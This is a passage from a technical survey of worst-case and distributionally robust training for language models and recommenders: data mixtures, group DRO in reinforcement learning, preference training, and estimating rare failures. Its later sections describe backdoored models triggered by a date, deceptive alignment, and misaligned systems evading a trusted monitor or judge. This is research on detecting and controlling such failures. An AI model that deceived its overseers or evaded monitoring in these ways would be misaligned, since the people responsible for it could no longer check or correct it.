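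This process takes more computation as the list of domains grows, and developers add and revise datasets throughout a project. Chen and colleagues keep the old proportions among the domains that haven't changed and recalculate only the rest. Over five updates that ended with 64 domains, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than recalculating the full mixture each time. The final mixture improved average performance by 11.6% over proportional shares, which was 95% of the gain from full recalculation.

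*Olmix* discusses DoReMi only as related work. Chen and colleagues accept that DoReMi has worked in some settings, but they cite earlier analysis that found its update rule suboptimal, and they note that people generally consider swarm methods simpler to implement. They compare their design choices with those of six existing methods, all of which are swarm methods.

A small change would make this method minimise a worst case. The method already has a formula for each task, so its last step could minimise the largest predicted loss relative to a reference mixture, instead of the average. The proxy runs would be the same, and the problem would stay convex, so an exact solver would still work. However, the maximum depends on the task with the highest predicted relative loss, which may be the task whose formula has the largest error. Averaging partly cancels such errors, but even the average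 needed a penalty to prevent the solver from choosing a mixture that looked good because of them.

Language-model developers generally prefer average-case objectives. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, defines the aim of data mixing as finding the mixture that maximises the model's performance, usually measured in practice by loss on a held-out evaluation set.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

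The clearest recent use of group DRO in post-training comes from Tencent. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a standard method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes four solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes solutions that scored above the average of the four more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

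Standard GRPO treats every problem alike. Panaganti and colleagues sort problems into ten bins by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight solutions is correct. They estimate this from recent attempts, so a problem changes bins as the model improves. The estimate has to cross a boundary by a certain margin before the problem moves, which keeps noise from moving it back and forth.

They then test two adversaries separately. Prompt-GDRO multiplies each problem's contribution to the update by a weight that grows exponentially with the recent loss of its bin. It tracks this loss with a moving average that loses 12% of its old value at every step, so after 20 steps only 8% of a spike's initial effect remains, whereas standard group DRO adds up all past losses.

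Rollout-GDRO changes how many solutions the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four, and leaves the weights unchanged. This could help because, as Panaganti and colleagues show, the noise in the update is lowest when the number of solutions per problem is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. With two bins of equal size and variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is two solutions per problem in the first bin and six in the second, which cuts the combined variance by 20% compared with four in each. Rollout-GDRO's objective is an average over all problems, so only Prompt-GDRO is a worst-case method in the usual sense.

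The researchers trained three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 problems. The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The single-attempt columns show our average over the paper's six benchmarks, counting AIME 2024 and 2025 as one benchmark.

| Model | GRPO, single attempt | Prompt-GDRO, single attempt | Rollout-GDRO, single attempt | GRPO, pass@8 | Prompt-GDRO, pass@8 | Rollout-GDRO, pass@8 |
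|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 25.8 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 43.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Pass@8 improved by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 9% to 13%. Single-attempt accuracy improved by 2.5 to 5.6 points on average. These are good results for a method that needs no extra solutions, but they come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every method look better than a stopping point fixed in advance would. Rollout-GDRO, which has no worst-case objective, did about as well as Prompt-GDRO, so much of the benefit may come from directing effort to where the model can learn.

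### Which problems got the extra weight?

The weight went mostly to bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 60% and 90%, and not to the problems that the model never solved. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, pass@8 is $1-(1-p)^8$, so a single attempt at even these problems succeeds only 11% to 25% of the time. In the lowest bin, a single attempt succeeds at most 1.3% of the time.

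With four solutions per problem, at least 95% of the visits to a problem in the lowest bin produce no correct solution, and so no training signal. A larger weight can't help on those visits, because multiplying a signal of zero by 15 leaves it at zero. At a success rate of 18%, four solutions include both right and wrong ones 55% of the time, and twelve solutions do so 91% of the time. This may be why generating more solutions helped as much as increasing the weight.

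The loss that sets the weights also differs from the failure rate. GRPO scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem, so the scores average to zero whether the model solves the problem often or rarely. As the paper defines it, the loss just after sampling is therefore close to zero for every bin, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The bin with the highest loss may not be the one where the model fails most often. Panaganti and colleagues call the favoured bins a "learnable frontier", which describes the target more accurately than "worst case".

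The main results don't include worst-group accuracy. The ten bins couldn't provide a useful figure, because the lowest bin holds the problems that the model almost never solves, so its accuracy is near zero by definition, however good the model becomes. The number of problems in that bin can change, however. By the end of training, it was almost empty for the 8-billion-parameter model but still held about 45% of the problems for the smallest model. The paper's only direct evidence that worst-case training helped the worst group comes from a separate small study on the MATH benchmark. Worst-group accuracy for single attempts was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler form put nearly all its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread its weight over about 24.

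### When groups of people disagree

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the language model learns to make the preferred answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with one loss. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, set it out as

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l)}\Big]\Big),$$

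where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the original model's probability, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair and falls as the model raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly it falls.

If most comparisons come from one group of people, the average loss mainly reflects that group's taste. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies group DRO to DPO, so that training minimises the loss of the group that the model serves worst. It also offers a compromise between average and worst case:

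$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g+\chi\max_gL_g.$$

Here, $L_g$ is the average DPO loss in group $g$, $\mu_g$ is the group's weight in the average, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst case. The paper recommends a compromise between the two because minimising the worst case alone can make the average much worse.

For example, suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who always prefer the short answer and 20% from people who always prefer the long one. Both groups use the same prompts, so the model can't adapt its answers to the group. The table gives the best achievable losses when $\mu_g$ equals each group's share.

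| $\chi$ | Loss, majority | Loss, minority | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.375 or more | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At the bottom of the table, both groups have the loss they started with. The fairest model has learned nothing about length from the comparisons, because any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. Worst-case training is more useful when the groups want different things on different prompts, or when the prompt indicates who is asking, because the model can then improve for one group without getting worse for the other.

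Another method, distributionally robustified DPO (Dr. DPO), has a similar name but the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues designed it for data in which some comparisons have the preferred and rejected answers the wrong way round. As Rakhmasari and colleagues write it, the objective for $n$ comparisons with DPO losses $\ell_i$ is

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big).$$

Dr. DPO uses the tilted loss with a negative tilt, $t=-1/\beta'$, so it reduces the weight of comparisons with a high loss. If two comparisons have losses of 0.2 and 3.0 and $\beta'=1$, their shares of the weight are 94% and 6%. The underlying problem maximises the model's performance over the distributions in the neighbourhood, so it selects the most favourable one instead of the least favourable. If a high loss comes from a minority whose taste the model hasn't learned, rather than from a mistake,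 Dr. DPO gives less weight to the people whom group-robust training is meant to protect. A developer therefore can't tell from the label "distributionally robust" whether a method raises or lowers the weight of high-loss examples.

Rakhmasari and colleagues trained models to answer questions about European financial regulation using DPO, Dr. DPO, group-robust training and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. On 100 new questions, supervised fine-tuning got the highest scores from language models acting as judges. But it scored lowest on matching the citations in the regulator's official answers, because most of its many citations were unsupported. DPO and group-robust training had the highest citation scores among the fine-tuned models, and the researchers describe the two together as the better trade-off. The result is therefore no evidence for adding a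 worst-case objective to DPO. It also concerns overall quality rather than quality in the worst-performing group.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some objectives reward a model when at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@8 measures this for eight attempts, though Panaganti and colleagues use it only to sort problems and report results, and train on the ordinary reward. Such objectives favour a model's best attempts, whereas reliability depends on its worst. Suppose model C has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model D always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. If attempts are independent, C is expected to solve about 99.6% of problems at least once in eight attempts but only about 0.4% on all eight, while D scores 60% on both measures.

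| | Single attempt correct | At least one of eight correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Model D | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model C is better if a tool such as a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out a correct attempt. Model D is better for a user who gets one answer and can't check it, and much better if every answer has to be right, as in a long task where any mistake spoils the result.

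Like worst-case training, an objective based on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, puts more weight on hard problems. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@8 by $8(1-p)^7$ times as much. This factor is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%, so the objective gives little weight to a problem once the model solves it about half the time. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would give a user with one attempt per problem 40 more correct answers in every hundred, but would add less than half a percentage point to pass@8. The objective also does not discourage rare harmful outputs, since seven bad answers don't lower the score if the eighth is good.

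### Research papers and released models

Most of this work consists of research experiments. DoReMi came from Google DeepMind and Stanford, and its acknowledgements include the team behind Google's chatbot Bard, but this doesn't show that Google used it for a product. Panaganti and colleagues call their paper exploratory and leave training with both adversaries to future work. They started from models that Alibaba had already released, so their results are not evidence of how Alibaba trained them.

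Developers mostly used other methods to choose the documented data mixtures of released models. Google trained PaLM (2022) on a dataset whose creators had tuned the mixture on test tasks. OLMo 1.7 used nearly proportional shares, but with Wikipedia doubled and the web collection Common Crawl halved. Its developers didn't publish how they chose these adjustments, and Held and colleagues suspect they used intuition and small experiments. For Olmo 3, the institute used the averaged objective in *Olmix*. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes extensive experiments on small proxy models, with labels for individual documents instead of whole domains.

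At least one openly released model family is an exception. In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), Xia and colleagues pruned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then continued to train the smaller models. During this training, they drew more text from any domain whose loss was still above a reference level, instead of multiplying its loss, and set the domains' shares with an exponential update like DoReMi's. They wanted all domains to reach their reference levels at about the same time, to avoid wasting tokens on domains that had already recovered.

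## Can training target failures too rare to appear in the data?

Reweighting cannot help with a failure that never appears in the training set, because the failure adds nothing to the loss at any weight. To train against it, a developer has to produce it on purpose or estimate its probability without waiting for it to happen.

### How much can testing rule out?

If a system fails independently on a fraction $p$ of cases, then $n$ tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$.

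| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 100 million queries | Chance that this many tests include a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 | 95% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | almost 100% |

A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 test samples, but at 100 million queries a day it happens about 100 times daily. These figures assume that the test samples resemble real queries. If one example turns up in training, a worst-case method can give it a large weight, but a large network can memorise it, and the developer has no second example to check whether it has.

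Rare failures can come from an unusual input or from an unlikely output. Language models usually pick each token at random, so a model can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

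### Searching for inputs that cause failures

Adversarial training creates the missing examples. It solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(\theta;x',y_i),$$

where $S(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of input $x_i$ that the developer wants the model to withstand. For images, it often contains every picture whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that examples move, whereas here each example has its own limit.

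For each example in a batch, an inner search changes the input in small steps that raise the loss while keeping it inside $S(x_i)$. An outer step then updates the model on the altered inputs with their original labels. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradients as ERM. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, so the search replaces or adds tokens.

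An ordinary image network gets almost none of these altered images right. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks get 27% to 64% of them right on CIFAR-10, when each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The CIFAR-10 networks are 82% to 94% accurate on unaltered images, while the benchmark's ordinary reference network is 99.44% accurate, so even the most accurate of them makes about ten times as many errors. The loss of accuracy remains substantial when the two networks share an architecture. Some robust networks matched the reference, but only when the limit on the attack applied to the overall length of the change instead of to each colour value.

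A linear classifier shows how this loss of accuracy can arise. Suppose it adds up 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 can lower its score by 0.3. If it relied instead on one feature with a weight of 1, the same shift would lower its score by only 0.03. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong features over many weak ones, even if the weak ones together are very accurate on normal images.

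The compute needed to make a model resist attacks can grow more slowly than the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured this compute, including the search, for Pythia language models of different sizes. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% at two successive checkpoints, with ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. All 16 runs on a spam-detection task reached it. On two other tasks, the compute grew as roughly the 0.35 and 0.40 power of model scale, so a model ten times as large needed about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much. These exponents are rough estimates, with intervals from about 0.15 to 0.55.

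Those runs used a search guided by the model's own gradients. When training used random tokens instead, no model of any size reached the target at any checkpoint. A model that resists one search can remain vulnerable to a stronger one, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes transfer between search methods as generally weak. Adversarial training also does not address inputs outside $S(x_i)$, such as a waterbird in snow.

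The most worrying failures may be ones that no practical search can trigger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model can distinguish simulated dates from real ones, a search may never find an input that triggers the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training, as a particularly dangerous case for adversarial training.

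### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution $q$, in which the failure is common, then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of case $x$,

$$\Pr_p(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ fails}\}\Big].$$

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and $q$ makes every way of failing 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples then fail, each failure gets a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate is one in a million with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling needs 100 million samples for the same precision. But if there are two equally likely ways to fail and $q$ produces only one of them, the estimate will be about half the true value, and it will be impossible to detect the error from the samples.

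Wu and Hilton tested estimates of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on 4.3 billion samples of each type of input. Each method being tested could call the model only about 65,000 times. In that many random samples, even the most common of these events would appear less than once on average.

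Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score, treating the positions as independent. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, without searching for a failing input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

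The table shows the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, calculated from the researchers' squared errors on a logarithmic scale. It uses a constant guess as a stand-in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
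| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The best method for the largest model was therefore typically wrong by a factor of five. Even this figure depends on a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. Without the correction, the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

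Parulekar and Liu's method, which they apply to activations, divides a rare event into stages. If a tenth of samples pass the first threshold, and a tenth of the samples drawn from beyond each threshold pass the next, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. The resulting estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's but more scattered. Their method did best on the one- and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, which tends to overestimate.

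To estimate how often a model produces a rare output, researchers can sample from an altered version of the model. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations towards unsafe answers, sample from it, and reweight the results to correct for the steering. For probabilities down to about one in 10,000, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that an estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the probability for another. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 innocent rewordings.

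In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a model's weights to make a rare event more common, while limiting how far the altered model drifts from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one class of events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged across events. They chose events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of a particular token, but an event such as an agent deleting a company's database is much harder to recognise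 and to steer a model towards.

### Forecasting from the worst queries seen so far

A developer may care more about the worst of a million prompts than about any one prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, even if the model never shows that behaviour in testing. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities, using a result from extreme value theory. If only one query in $n$ has a probability above $Q(n)$, then $-\log Q(n)$ should fall as a power of $n$.

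Suppose the top query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the top query in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative logarithm of the chance falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 for the top query in 10,000, which is a chance of 0.2%. The forecast for the top query in 100,000 is then 1.7%, far higher than the chance for any query tested.

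Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed badly, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

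The largest extrapolation in these experiments was three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six, and Jones and colleagues expect the same trend to hold that far but could not check it. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't cover users who change tactics or put the model to new uses.

The frequency of rare failures can be estimated without access to a model's weights, but what the estimate means then depends on the artificial prompts used to produce it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the staged approach to random prompts built from another model's vocabulary. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. They present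 the results as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

### Can an estimate serve as a training signal?

If a developer can estimate the probability of a failure, and the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, gradient descent can reduce that probability. Wu and Hilton propose this method but don't test it. They point out that with importance sampling, the method amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from the failing inputs that the sampling finds. If it finds none, the estimate is zero and gradient descent has nothing to reduce.

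The same limit applies to rare outputs. The gradient of the log failure probability is the average gradient of log-probability over failing outputs. An altered model like Yang and colleagues' could supply those outputs far faster than ordinary sampling. Training on them would make them less likely, but would not directly affect kinds of failure that the altered model doesn't produce.

Extrapolation could add something new because it can give a positive estimate of the failure probability, and therefore a gradient, even when nobody has found a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because the codes behave as if they were random. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find ways to estimate failure probabilities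 in neural networks that also don't require a failing input.

Current methods are far from being able to target failures too rare to appear in the data. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a method that samples no inputs gives the best estimates of a rare event's probability when that probability is below 1/N, where N is the number of samples available to the other methods. In that range, ordinary sampling does worse than always estimating zero, because a single chance hit produces a huge overestimate. But the networks tested have random weights, so they haven't learned anything that could violate the method's assumptions.

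Training can also exploit errors in the estimate. QLD is accurate only if its two parts are nearly independent. Training a model to lower QLD's estimate could make the parts depend on each other in the rare failing cases, which might reduce the estimate without making the failure less likely. An estimator that is accurate on finished models would therefore also need to be tested on models trained to lower its estimates.

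### Training on the worst outcomes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards, usually with the aim of maximizing the average reward. Some earlier methods also limit average harm, but *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that harmless outputs can then offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 10, the average is only 0.1. CVaR at 1%, which is the average over the worst 1% of answers, is 10.

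When outcomes are rewards, CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$, and training tries to raise it. For a model $\pi_\theta$ that produces output $y$ with reward $R$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-v)\,\mathbf 1\{R\le v\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $v$ is the reward that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. Every output above $v$ contributes nothing, so few outputs in a batch carry any gradient, as in CVaR training on a fixed dataset, and the model learns nothing from its successes. The gradient can also vanish altogether. If 10% of outputs get the lowest possible reward, then $v$ equals that reward, and $R-v$ is zero for every output that counts.

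*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore starts training on all the data and concentrates on the worst outcomes only later, so the model first learns to produce successful outputs and not just harmless ones. Its method, RA-RLHF, also keeps the model close to a version already fine-tuned on good examples. The paper reports that, compared with models trained on the average reward, the resulting models are more cautious on negative or toxic prompts and do better over all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains one model for a range of values of $\alpha$, so users can choose how cautious it should be without retraining.

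These methods work on toxic outputs common enough to appear during training. At $\alpha=1\%$, CVaR gives a one-in-a-million failure at most 100 times its ordinary weight, and only if the failure occurs during training. A run of 150 batches with 1,024 outputs each has about a 14% chance of including it at least once, and making $\alpha$ smaller doesn't change that chance.

### Can the rest of the system handle the failure instead?

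A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes fail and limit the damage. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever the agent outputs. For actions that the agent does need, a monitor can check each one first. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer trusts does the checking. The forum comment *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* argues that this solves most but not all of the problems that tail-risk estimation is meant to solve. The monitor could be conservative and flag any part of an action that it doesn't understand.

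At 100 million queries a day, a monitor that catches 99% of one-in-a-million failures lets through about one a day instead of 100. Showing that it misses at most 1% takes about 300 staged failures, all of them caught, whereas showing that a model alone fails only once in 100 million queries would take 300 million tests without a failure. However, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would stop 100,000 a day.

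A test on 300 staged failures measures only how well the monitor catches failures like those. The monitor may miss exactly the unfamiliar inputs that confuse the model, and if the two tend to fail together, a 99% catch rate in tests may be far lower in use. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades a judge. Some actions also have no safe fallback while the monitor checks them. But estimating how likely a failure is, or training against it, also requires something that can recognise it, so those approaches don't avoid the problem of a weak detector.

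Monitoring also collects the examples that the training set lacked. If a system handles 100 million queries a day and a failure occurs once per million queries, a monitor that catches 99% of these failures collects about 99 examples a day, which soon add up to enough for reweighting to work. This doesn't help when the first failure to get past the monitor would be catastrophic.

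## How common is worst-case training in industry, and what do teams do instead?

We know of no count of deployed models trained with DRO or CVaR, so the judgement that such training is uncommon rests on indirect evidence. Apart from work on language models' data mixtures, nearly all the cases described below are research tests, and the clearest exception is an experiment Google ran on people's phones. Engineers who describe how they protect users from a model's failures talk mostly about data, tests and monitoring.

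### Why absence is hard to prove

A network trained by group DRO can have the same architecture as one trained by ERM, so an outsider usually can't tell which objective produced it. Banks have good reason to keep their fraud detection code private, as do online shops with their ranking code. A company could also use a robust loss in one of its hundreds of models without anyone thinking it worth a paper.

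Counting company papers can overestimate how common worst-case training is in industry, because an experiment by a company's staff may not lead to a product. *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure* (2023) calls DRO "widely adopted" as a solution to distribution shift, but a method can be common in research papers without being widely used in products.

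Interviews give more direct evidence, but the two studies described below had only 18 participants each, and neither was designed to measure the use of DRO. Even if 18 randomly chosen engineers all said they had never used DRO, as many as 15% of engineers could have used it, at 95% confidence.

### Google's keyboard experiment

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. On phones, for example, each device trains a copy on its own text, and a server combines the results. Phones usually take part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so the training text may differ from what people type when they use the model. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) therefore proposed a method that is in effect group DRO with the participants as groups.

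At Google, Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapted this objective to millions of phones. The theoretical guarantee depends on the smallest number of examples in any group, and a single phone may have only a few hundred. They pooled the phones into a few large domains instead. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The server sends a random set of phones the current model and a multiplier for each domain, which is the domain's weight divided by its recent number of examples.
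2. Each phone measures the model's loss on its own text, trains the model, and returns the new parameters with its loss and number of examples.
3. The server averages the parameters, counting phones from heavily weighted domains more, and then updates the domain weights with the exponential rule of group DRO.

A cryptographic technique called secure aggregation lets the server see only totals, so no phone has to reveal its domain. With three domains, the method adds only 12 numbers to each phone's exchange with the server per round.

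The live experiment trained a model to predict the next word on Spanish keyboards, with domains for Argentina, the United States and a set of other Latin American countries. It ran for 3,000 rounds with 500 phones per round, and processed about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

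| Training | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all phones | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary, Argentina only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-case, all phones | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

Worst-case training reduced perplexity in Argentina, the domain where it was highest under ordinary training, but raised it by 8 to 10 points in the other two domains. The highest perplexity in any domain rose from 56.0 to 60.6, so by this measure the model did worse on the quantity that the method is meant to minimise. Ro and colleagues nevertheless present the reduction in Argentina as a success. The model's results are close to those of the model trained only on Argentina, which suggests that Argentina ended up with most of the weight. Since the weights depend on the sum of past losses, they may not have had time to shift back.

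In a simulation with posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, worst-case training lowered the highest perplexity only from 53.1 to 52.7, while raising perplexity on questions, the easier domain, from 43.4 to 52.7. Results were better in a test on handwritten characters, where accuracy on high-school writers, the group with lower accuracy under ordinary training, rose from 82.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy on the other group fell from 86.3% to 84.9%.

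Ro and colleagues don't say whether the Spanish model replaced the one in use, so this is a live test, not a confirmed deployment. Live tests also leave little room for tuning. In the English keyboard experiments in *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), feedback was too slow for an extensive search for the best settings, so the researchers reused many from earlier work.

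### Recommending the next item

Sequential recommenders predict the next item a person will want from the items they have already looked at. In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) compared ERM with several alternatives on SASRec, a widely studied sequential recommender. Some of the researchers worked at Amazon, and two others did the work as interns there. The study used two public datasets, Retailrocket (364,943 product views by 22,178 visitors to an online shop) and MovieLens (about a million film ratings by 6,040 people).

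They divided users by taste (niche, diverse or popular, according to how many of a user's items were popular) and, separately, by length of history (short, medium or long). For each division they tried three sets of group sizes, with the groups supplying equal thirds, 20–60–20% or 10–80–10% of the training data.

Group DRO used its standard update, while Streaming DRO, which Wen and colleagues introduced for recommenders in 2022, smoothed each group's loss over recent batches before updating the group weights. Both methods require each user to belong to exactly one group. CVaR trained on the users with the highest losses in each batch and needed no groups. The simpler alternatives weighted items or groups by their inverse frequency, or by the logarithm of their inverse frequency.

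The test hid each user's last item, and the model ranked all the items. The score, NDCG@20, is 1 if the hidden item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 if outside the top 20. The next table gives the results on Retailrocket when users were grouped by both taste and length, with the data split into equal thirds each way. Brackets show the grouping used in training.

| Method | Niche | Diverse | Popular | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
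|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.212 | 0.208 | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Group DRO (taste) | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Streaming DRO (taste) | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.246 | 0.194 | 0.345 | 0.245 | 0.230 |
| Group DRO (length) | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.347 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Streaming DRO (length) | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.202 | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
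| CVaR | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

CVaR raised the overall score by 8% and the score of the worst group, users with short histories, by 11%. It had the best score in every group except long histories, where streaming DRO was slightly ahead. Training on length groups worked better than training on taste groups, even for the niche, diverse and popular users. Acharya and colleagues point out that developers can't know in advance which grouping will work best, and that training a separate model for each one is impractical.

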